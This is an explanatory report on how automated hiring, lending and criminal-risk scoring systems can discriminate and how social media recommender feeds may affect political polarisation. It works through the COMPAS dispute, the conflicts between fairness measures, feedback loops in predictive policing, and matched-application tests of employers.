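# Discrimination and polarisation from AI decision and recommendation systems: evidence and policy responses

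## Decision systems, recommender systems and the two harms

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or classifies people to make or guide a decision about them, such as whom to interview, whom to lend to or whose benefit claim to investigate. A recommender system is software that selects and orders posts, videos, adverts or other items for each user of a service. Over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Billions of people use social media platforms whose feeds are arranged by recommender systems.

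Critics accuse decision systems mainly of discrimination, meaning worse treatment or worse outcomes for people who share a trait such as race, sex, age or disability. They accuse recommender systems mainly of increasing hostility between political camps. Judging either charge requires some knowledge of what the software does and clear definitions of "discrimination" and "polarisation".

### One job application

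A woman who applies to a large company may be screened by software the company buys from a vendor, pymetrics. The screening steps are unusually well known because Bommasani and colleagues obtained the vendor's records for December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Before she applies, at least 50 people who already do the job play a set of online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. A model learns to tell their results, the positive examples, from random profiles in the vendor's database, the negative ones. The label it learns to predict is therefore roughly "plays like someone who already works here", which differs from "will do the job well". The employer can reduce this difference by choosing its best workers as the positive examples, and this choice is its main influence on the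 model.

The applicant then plays 12 or 16 games. Pymetrics' software turns her play into numerical features, which a model uses to calculate a score between 0 and 1. Employers see "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it, though some prefer three colours or five bands. On average, 41.8% of applications score below 0.5. Pymetrics keeps her game results for 330 days and reuses them if she applies to another of its clients.

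In the final, human step, the employer decides whom to interview. A recruiter is free to ignore the system's advice, so how automated the decision is depends a good deal on how busy the recruiter is. The average position attracts 2,404 applications, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because nobody could read so many by hand. This assumption is reasonable, but earlier research that they cite, on smaller pools, found that applicants ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time.

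Screening software is also only one part of hiring. In *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) describe hiring as a series of small decisions that add up. They cite the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who worked inside an elite firm for nine months and describes about nine stages of hiring at such firms, from recruitment events to the final "sell". Groups can fare differently at any stage, so a study of the software alone will miss any differences that arise at the others.

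A lender's system has the same parts but a different label, such as whether past borrowers repaid. A welfare agency's label might be whether past investigators found fraud.

### One post

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a single post through the 2025 version of that code. The post was a reply by a user with a paid blue checkmark, and it was a candidate for the feed of someone who did not follow that user.

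The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from elsewhere. The reply comes in through one of roughly 35 sources that search outside the viewer's network. Filters remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the viewer has already seen.

Next, a ranking model estimates 15 probabilities for each post, one for each action the viewer might take, such as liking, replying or reposting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's base score. At the code's default settings, it then multiplies the score of this particular post by 0.75 because it is a reply and by 0.75 again because the viewer does not follow its author, which leaves 0.5625 of the base score. The system orders the posts by score, runs some optional filters for content such as spam and violence, and mixes in adverts and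 suggestions of accounts to follow.

X released a newer codebase in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The system that X (2026) described with its May update keeps the same basic structure, but a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now makes the predictions from the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares. The system gives positive weights to likes and reposts and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, so a post ranks lower if the model predicts that it will annoy the viewer into blocking someone.

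Most large platforms rely on some form of engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Posts compete for places in an order that differs for every viewer, and unlike in the hiring case, no threshold separates accepted posts from rejected ones. What the viewer does also becomes data for later predictions.

### Two legal meanings of discrimination

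Discrimination law protects people who share certain traits, and lawyers call them protected groups. US law recognises two main kinds of violation, which roughly correspond to "direct" and "indirect" discrimination in European law.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup on this ground in 2022. It alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, excluding more than 200 applicants. Ordinary code could apply such age limits without machine learning. According to HR Dive, one applicant was allegedly rejected immediately after giving her real date of birth, then offered an interview when she reapplied about a day later with a more recent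 date and otherwise identical details. The company denied the allegations and settled in 2023 for $365,000. The settlement also barred it from asking for a date of birth before making a job offer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases.

Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives the example of a lender that judges applicants by income and employment. The rule mentions no group, but where some groups have much more difficulty getting well-paid jobs, it will turn away more of their members. Whether that is unlawful depends on the justification, for instance on how well income predicts repayment and whether a less harmful rule would serve the lender equally well.

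A model that is not given data on race can still have a disparate impact, because other data can act as a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. Postcodes often act as a proxy for race.

US employment guidance uses a rough numerical test called the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If software recommends 60 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 42/60, or 0.7. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the gap is too large to attribute to chance. A low ratio does not prove a violation, and the impact ratio is only one of several measures of fairness, some of which conflict.

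In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional, and the EEOC has since moved to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the department's opinion binds only the EEOC and does not change the statute.

### What "polarisation" covers

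People use the word for at least four things, and a good deal of confusion about social media comes from sliding between them.

Most research on feeds and hostility measures affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust of the opposing political side. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, distinguish it from disagreement, which they regard as a basic feature of democracy and not necessarily harmful. In their account, disagreement becomes a problem when it turns into strong loyalty to one's own group and hostility to the other. They link this to political intolerance and weaker support for democratic norms, but acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for some of these links.

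Ideological polarisation is the distance between the two sides' views on policy. It is different from hostility between them, which can be strong even when they agree on most issues and weak when they are far apart on an issue such as taxation.

A platform's feed has content skew if it shows more posts favouring one party than a neutral ordering would, whether or not this changes users' views.

The "filter bubble" is the claim that personalisation reduces variety by showing each person mainly what they already agree with. It is easy to confuse with skew, but a more skewed feed can show some people more variety. For example, a feed that pushed Republican posts to everybody would be heavily skewed, but it would show Democrats more of the other side than they would otherwise see.

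Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) degrees. If a Democrat rates Democrats at 80 and Republicans at 25, her gap is 55 degrees. Researchers average these gaps across respondents and compare the averages between groups or over time. In the United States, the average gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, according to Stray and colleagues. That rate is a useful benchmark for effects that look tiny on a 100-point scale.

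The gap can shrink even as someone's feelings towards the other party get colder. If the same woman later answers 68 for her own party and 20 for Republicans, her gap falls to 48, although she feels colder towards Republicans than before, because she has cooled even more on her own party. Both answers are therefore worth looking at as well as the difference.

Evidence about one of the four does not necessarily apply to another. When researchers working with Meta directly targeted the supposed bubble by reducing the amount of content from like-minded sources in Facebook feeds, they found no effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues in which switching users between algorithmic and chronological feeds had mixed effects on political opinions and no effect on affective polarisation.

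### Why study the two harms together

Hiring software and social media feeds both optimise something measurable in place of what their owners, or the public, want. Hiring software models who resembles current staff, when the employer wants good workers. A feed ranks posts by predicted reactions, though the reader may want to be informed or amused. These proxies are often decent, but they can cause harm where they differ from the real aim, for example if the current staff are mostly of one race, or if people reply most to posts that make them angry.

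Little is known about how good the stand-ins are. Narayanan writes that, as far as he is aware, vendors of hiring tools have never allowed independent audits of validity, which test whether the scores predict job performance. Audits for bias are much more common. This makes him distrust the whole emphasis on discrimination, since a tool could treat every group alike and still score applicants almost at random. This is a fair point, and it limits what a clean bias audit can establish, but it doesn't make unequal rejection rates any less of a problem for the people rejected.

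Both kinds of system are also hard for outsiders to inspect. Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics only because the company gave them data. Non-disclosure agreements covered its proprietary information, but the company had no power to veto the research. X has been more open than most platforms, but Bekavac and Mayer still found 13 points at which its running code depends on something it has not released. The missing parts include the ranking model and the working values of the 30 weights that decide how much a like or a reply counts. The public code sets all 30 to zero. Bekavac and Mayer also cite a 2025 review of 176 studies of algorithms, only one of which had inspected source code directly.

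Discrimination wrongs identifiable people, whereas affective polarisation is a change in a population. The EEOC could count the applicants iTutorGroup allegedly turned away, and a settlement could compensate them. If a feed makes millions of users one degree colder towards their opponents, no single user can show that the feed changed her attitude, and there may be nobody to compensate even if the political damage is large. Anti-discrimination law therefore has no obvious counterpart for polarisation. The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse, alongside risks to fundamental rights.

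Neither harm is limited to one kind of system. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that recommender systems do not grant or deny opportunities, "at least not directly", but can serve some groups of users worse than others, favour some creators over others and spread stereotypes. A feed that shows a job advert mostly to men, for example, comes close to a hiring decision because it affects who learns about the job.

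### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have approached both harms with a wide range of methods, and each answers a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and simulation | Could this mechanism cause the harm, and under which assumptions? | Whether real systems and people fit the assumptions |
| Controlled tests, such as matched job applications | Does changing only the cue to race, sex or another trait change the result? | How large the gap is among real applicants, who differ in other ways too |
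| Records from deployed systems | Did real people in different groups get different outcomes or errors? | Often, why they did |
| Investigations by journalists, courts and regulators | How did an organisation build and use this system, and what happened to people? | How typical the case is |
| Outside tests of platforms, such as test adverts and automated accounts | What does the platform show, and to whom? | Whether it changes what anyone thinks or feels |
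| Field experiments on real users | Does changing the feed change attitudes or behaviour? | What would happen if everybody's feed changed for years |

In a correspondence test, researchers send employers applications that are identical except for a cue such as the applicant's name. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan interpret this as a test of "blindness", meaning whether the decision-maker directly uses the trait the cue signals. The method probably understates how far irrelevant characteristics affect real applicants, because the matched applications also share a neighbourhood and everything else that might act as a proxy. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn against treating a pass on any such test as a certificate of fairness.

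Field experiments give the best evidence on whether feeds change attitudes, but they too may understate the effect. Stray and colleagues altered feeds through a browser extension on desktop computers. The extension could not change the feeds on participants' phones, and it did not change the feeds of people they knew or the incentives of people writing the posts. Stray and colleagues expect the same change would have a larger effect if the platforms made it.

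## How unequal decisions arise and why measures of fairness conflict

An automated decision system can treat groups unequally even if nobody who built or bought it wanted it to. Most of the causes lie in the training data and can be shown with small examples.

### Labels, samples and proxies

A model reproduces the patterns in the outcomes it is trained to predict, including any prejudice. Suppose a firm's recruiters used to interview 30 of every 100 qualified men and 15 of every 100 equally qualified women. If the firm trains a résumé screener to predict who got an interview, an accurate screener will score women lower. More records of the same kind will only make it match the recruiters' decisions more closely. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that showed bias against women. Narayanan counts this among the few cases where the problem really was a discriminatory algorithm and the company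 dealt with it.

A label can also accurately record something other than what the model is meant to predict. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show only whom the police arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that US police arrest Black and white people who commit the same offence at different rates, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. If 100 people in each of two equally large neighbourhoods use drugs, and police arrest 30 of them in one and 10 in the other, a model trained on arrests will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as three times as risky. Developers of crime scores often predict arrests for violent offences instead, because they believe those records are less distorted. A US health algorithm had a similar flaw because it used past spending as a measure of medical need.

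Some groups have few records in the training data, and because training usually minimises total error, they have little influence on the model. Suppose a lender has records of 950 borrowers born in the country and 50 recent immigrants. A short credit history indicates a higher risk of default among the 950, but among the immigrants it only reflects when they arrived. A model that applies the majority's pattern to everyone could misjudge all 50 immigrants and still be correct for about 95% of borrowers.

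In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial image programs had difficulty classifying the gender of dark-skinned people. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that a scarcity of training data on dark-skinned people may be one reason. They add that scarcity does little harm if the inputs predict the outcome in the same way for everyone. In that case, a lender with enough records could in theory train its model on white men alone.

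Deleting the protected trait from the inputs rarely removes the information about it. If 90% of people in one postcode are Black and 90% of people in a nearby one are white, a model that has the postcode can guess race correctly nine times in ten. In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, and said the choices were based on cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood, according to an investigation that Narayanan cites. Deleting every proxy as well is hardly practical, because nearly every useful input correlates to some degree with a protected trait.

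Deleting a trait such as sex from a model's inputs can even cause the discrimination it is meant to prevent. COMPAS is a commercial score, from 1 to 10, that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The version used in Broward County, Florida, ignores sex, although women there reoffend less often than men with similar records. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60%. A woman with a seven was about as risky as a man with a five, so a judge who treated equal scores as equal risk would be too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

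### Feedback loops

A system's decisions affect what people can learn later. An employer sees how well its recruits perform, but not how well the people its software rejected would have performed. Timnit Gebru, in her *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), describes the resulting loop in hiring, in which a tool trained on biased past decisions makes more biased decisions, which become training data for the next version.

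Researchers have worked out the feedback loop most fully for predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers discover crime only where they go, so patrols generate the arrests that seem to justify more patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls, each representing one of two areas, A and B. Each morning, the one officer who covers both areas draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball for that area goes into the urn.

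If crime is equally common in both areas, the officer should end up dividing the days equally, but the urn does not tend towards an equal split. If it starts with one ball for each area, every long-run split is equally likely, and chance events early on determine which one occurs. The outcome is worse if the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. The share of patrols going to B then tends towards 100%, with probability 1, because B's slightly higher arrest rate brings more visits, which bring more arrests.

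Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it, because reports come in from both areas wherever the officer is. If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 20% in the other area, a proportionate system would send A a third of the patrols. The formula derived by Ensign and colleagues gives A about 27% if reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight in the data, and about 9% if discoveries carry 90% of the weight.

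In an earlier simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the algorithm of PredPol, a widely used product, to real police records of drug crime in Oakland. They compared its predictions with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health data. The predictions differed widely from the estimated pattern of drug use and would have repeatedly sent police to the same, predominantly Black, neighbourhoods.

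Both studies rely on theory or simulation, and neither measures the size of the effect in a working police department. The urn model favours the police by assuming that its officer has no prejudice and finds crime at the true rate everywhere. It also assumes that crime counts alone determine where the officer goes, although a police chief could overrule them. Ensign and colleagues show that changing the software's inputs can stop the runaway effect, so the loop is a design fault that developers can avoid.

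### Definitions of fairness

Calling a system unfair requires choosing what to compare. The measures below are the most common. "Flagged" means that the system scored a person above its cut-off, and the "outcome" is whatever the system predicts, such as reoffending.

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (demographic or statistical parity) | The system selects or flags the same share of each group |
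| Equal error rates (error rate balance, equalised odds) | Groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag |
| Calibration | Among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the outcome |
| Predictive parity | Among flagged people, the same share of each group has the outcome; this share is the positive predictive value, or PPV |
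| Individual fairness | Similar people receive similar decisions |
| Counterfactual fairness | A person would have received the same decision as a member of another group |

Calibration and predictive parity are similar, but a score can satisfy the first without the second. Two groups may reoffend at the same rate at every score from 1 to 10, while most flagged people in one group score 5 and most in the other score 9. The score is calibrated, but the second group has a higher PPV because a larger share of its flagged people reoffend.

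Individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly, appeals to most people, but they find it hard to define "similar". Two applicants with identical grades are similar on paper, but one may have earned them at a much worse school. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who proposed the idea in 2012, did not specify how to measure similarity.

Counterfactual fairness requires estimating how a person's life would have gone if, for example, their race had been different. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use the example of college admissions. Hiding an applicant's race from the admissions office is not enough, because her race may have affected her schooling and through it her test scores. The office would have to estimate the scores she would have had if her race had been different. *Testing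 discrimination in practice* raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can say what stays the same when only a person's race changes, since accent and dress, for example, may be part of what people understand by race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that one prominent definition of this kind would, in their admissions example, require the college to admit everyone with equal probability, whatever their qualifications.

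### The impact ratio and the role of chance

Equal selection rates are the easiest requirement to check because the calculation requires no data on outcomes. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so it cannot calculate how often it was wrong to reject them. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that legal frameworks widely rely on equal selection rates when true outcomes are unavailable.

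Chance alone can push the impact ratio below the 0.8 threshold, so analysts add a significance test. The common version divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of the difference if only chance were at work:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups combined. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants were selected, z = 0.18/0.071, or about 2.5. The usual benchmark is about 2, which chance alone would exceed roughly 5% of the time, so this gap is probably not due to chance.

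The ratio and the test can disagree, usually because of the number of applicants. If a small firm selects six of ten white applicants and four of ten Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67, but the gap is not statistically significant (z = 0.9). If a large firm selects 60% of 10,000 white applicants and 57% of 10,000 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.95, but the gap is statistically significant (z = 4.3). Under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may count if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

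The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a test, the impact ratio for passing is 0.92, but women fail five times as often as men.

Employers and federal agencies have used the Uniform Guidelines for nearly 50 years, according to the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EEOC, in its regulatory agenda, projected that the guidelines' withdrawal would become final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027.

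### The COMPAS dispute

The argument that made these definitions famous began in May 2016, with an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes the method. ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to later criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated a score of five or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

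COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. It had also rated 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its critics had chosen the wrong measure. It considered the proper test to be predictive parity, which asks whether a higher score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among those with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Other researchers showed that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated.

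The two sides did not disagree about the figures, which came from the same data. The data contained a mistake, but it affects the dispute less than one might expect. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that, among people observed for less than two years, ProPublica had kept those who reoffended and dropped those who did not, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the PPV substantially. The false positive rate stays the same, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate barely changes.

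### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's complaint are connected by arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, here the share who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be its false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the system correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. The PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for each correctly flagged one. Multiplying gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

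FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, everything on the right is equal except p/(1 − p). The false positive rates must then differ. Take two groups of 1,000, with a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
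| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by letting either the false negative rates or the PPV differ between the groups. One option is to keep the PPV at 0.6 and flag far fewer people in group A. Lowering A's false positive rate to 17% this way would mean missing about 74% of A's reoffenders, compared with 40% of B's. The other option is to let the PPV differ. If both groups had a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%, 75% of flagged people in A would reoffend but only 56% in B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

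In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Applying COMPAS's PPV and false negative rate for Black defendants to white defendants, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 27%. The actual rate for white defendants was 23%, so the difference in base rates explains most of the gap from the 45% rate for Black defendants. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate, with PPV kept equal, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders.

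The gap can still cause harm. If a court jailed everyone with a higher score for 30 days and released everyone else, people in group A of the worked example who would never have reoffended would spend an average of 12 days in jail, against about five in group B. Chouldechova also checked whether the real gap came only from defendants with long records. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

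The conflict also arises in the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. The paper proves that no scoring method can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

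If scores are calibrated probabilities, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who reoffend. If a share p of the group reoffends, and the average score is x among those who do not reoffend and y among those who do, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same for two groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score also meets every condition, but those scores would not help a court distinguish between defendants.

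Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can all hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any assignment of scores, including a judge's mental estimates of risk. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that calibration is still compatible with equalising one kind of error, such as false negatives, but that doing so is no better than replacing some of an existing system's predictions at random.

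Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates too. A group's selection rate is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is the group's base rate (the share of its members who have the outcome), FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If the false negative rate is 40% and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups, a system flags 40% of a group whose base rate is 0.5 and 32% of one whose base rate is 0.3. With equal error rates, the selection rates can match only if the base rates are equal or if the system flags people with and without the outcome equally often, which would make it useless for predicting the outcome.

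### Whether unequal error rates are a problem

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that an even-handed system normally produces different error rates when groups differ in risk, so they do not regard the conflict between fairness measures as a tragic choice between good things.

A hypothetical court knows whether each defendant has a 10% or a 50% chance of reoffending, and detains everyone above 25%. Group A has 500 people at each level. Group B has 800 at 10% and 200 at 50%. The court treats people with the same risk identically, yet it detains 250 of the 700 people in A who would not have reoffended, or 36%, and 100 of the 820 in B, or 12%.

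Infra-marginality is economists' name for a problem with comparing error rates across groups. On this view, discrimination concerns people at the margin, so the test is whether a court detains a Black defendant at a level of risk where it would release a white one. An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the cut-off, so it depends heavily on how many high-risk people a group contains.

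Forcing false positive rates to match can harm people in both groups. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence and supposed that 25% was the right level for detention. Equalising the rates would require a cut-off of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Some white defendants would be detained despite a risk below 25%, and some Black defendants with a risk above it would be released. Since most violence involves people who know each other, the victims of those released would mostly come from their own communities.

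The false positive rate can also fall for bad reasons. If police begin arresting hundreds of low-risk Black people for minor drug offences and courts release them before trial, the number of people wrongly detained stays the same while the number who would not reoffend rises, so the rate falls even though Black residents are worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that they could equalise the Broward rates by discarding information about Black defendants until their scores were barely better than random. A 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates from pretrial scores did not pass.

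Calibration, one of Northpointe's preferred measures, is also a weak safeguard. Suppose Black loan applicants mostly live in postcodes with high default rates, and that within each postcode Black and white residents default equally often. A score based on postcode alone would be calibrated, yet a bank could use it to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many whose income and credit history would have qualified them. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

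The infra-marginality argument is convincing that an error gap proves little by itself, but it is less useful for defending a particular system. It relies on the scores being accurate estimates of individual risk and on mistakes being equally harmful whoever suffers them. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that both assumptions can fail. For example, they found that COMPAS overstated women's risk.

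### Where the base rates come from

The conflicts above all arise from unequal base rates, but measured base rates can be wrong if the labels are inaccurate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, but police catch 300 in one and 200 in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. Because the true rates are equal, a score could in principle satisfy every condition with respect to crimes committed, but researchers who have only arrest data would still report a conflict. They would also wrongly count someone who reoffends without getting caught as a false positive if the system flagged him and as a correct prediction if it did not.

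Chouldechova warns that fairness tests based on arrests, including ProPublica's and Northpointe's, may mislead if the chance of getting caught differs between groups. Many crimes go unsolved, and she cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Skewed arrest data may not explain the whole difference in rearrest rates between Black and white defendants. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, where arrests are thought to be less skewed. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this reflects a real difference, though they accept that past social and economic discrimination produced it. They think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for detecting a pattern that exists. But an accurate prediction can still perpetuate past injustice. Amazon may have correctly identified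 where same-day delivery was cheapest and still given worse service to neighbourhoods that segregation had made poor. Narayanan thinks no statistical definition of fairness can settle how much of that history a company must make up for, and that this should be decided through democratic politics.

Ordinary people also seem to care about what causes a disparity. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a user study, found that participants preferred models with equal outcomes when the groups performed equally or when participants had no information about performance. When performance differed, especially in a way that matched imbalances in the data, they judged models that preserved the difference to be fairer. Their judgements depended on what they believed had caused the disparity, which none of the formulas includes.

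### Whether comparing groups is enough

Narayanan objects to how the whole debate is framed. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, COMPAS would still help courts jail people for crimes they have not committed, based on a score that defendants can hardly understand or challenge. A measure that only compares groups cannot distinguish a system that wrongs everybody equally from one that wrongs nobody.

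Research on fairness usually leaves out the question of how high a risk should be before detention is justified. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents dreaded even short periods in jail so much that, by the researchers' estimate, only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. No existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If that is right, equalising a pretrial score's errors across groups improves the distribution of a harm that courts should mostly not be inflicting. The conclusion relies on hypothetical choices in a survey.

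How officials use a score also matters. The federal courts' Post Conviction Risk Assessment, for instance, helps direct efforts to reduce risk, so a high score may bring what Chouldechova describes as a benefit. A high false positive rate would then mean that a group received extra help it did not need.

Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness a "category error" because he thinks fairness belongs to the whole decision process, not to the software inside it. That goes a little far as a reason to stop comparing groups, since unequal treatment is a separate legal wrong whether or not the practice is otherwise sound, and he and his co-authors have themselves called equal error rates a meaningful diagnostic. His argument is stronger as a warning to look beyond the software. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although the score was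 no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban ones, and within any one county releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

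## Controlled tests with matched applications and test images

Comparing groups' selection rates or error rates seldom shows whether a decision-maker reacted to race or sex itself, because the groups also differ in many other ways. A correspondence test can show this, because researchers write the applications and change only the detail that signals race or sex. Economists first used the method on human employers. Researchers now also use it on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), which some employers use to screen applicants. Tests of face recognition have a similar advantage, since the testers know who is in each photograph.

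### Fictitious applicants and real employers

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known correspondence test. The researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with résumés adapted from real ones, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés for each advert. In each pair, one had a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. The researchers took the names from birth records and then asked people in Chicago what race each one suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not see them as Black names, although they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

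Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

An employer's response to a single advert proves very little about discrimination. In 83% of cases the employer called nobody back. Among employers who favoured one group, 111 favoured white names and 46 favoured Black names, and this imbalance points to discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, that their results may not apply to Black applicants with less distinctive names, and that newspaper adverts miss the many jobs people find through friends and relatives.

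Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US firms, enough to study individual companies. They sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs at each firm and sent four pairs of applications per job. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

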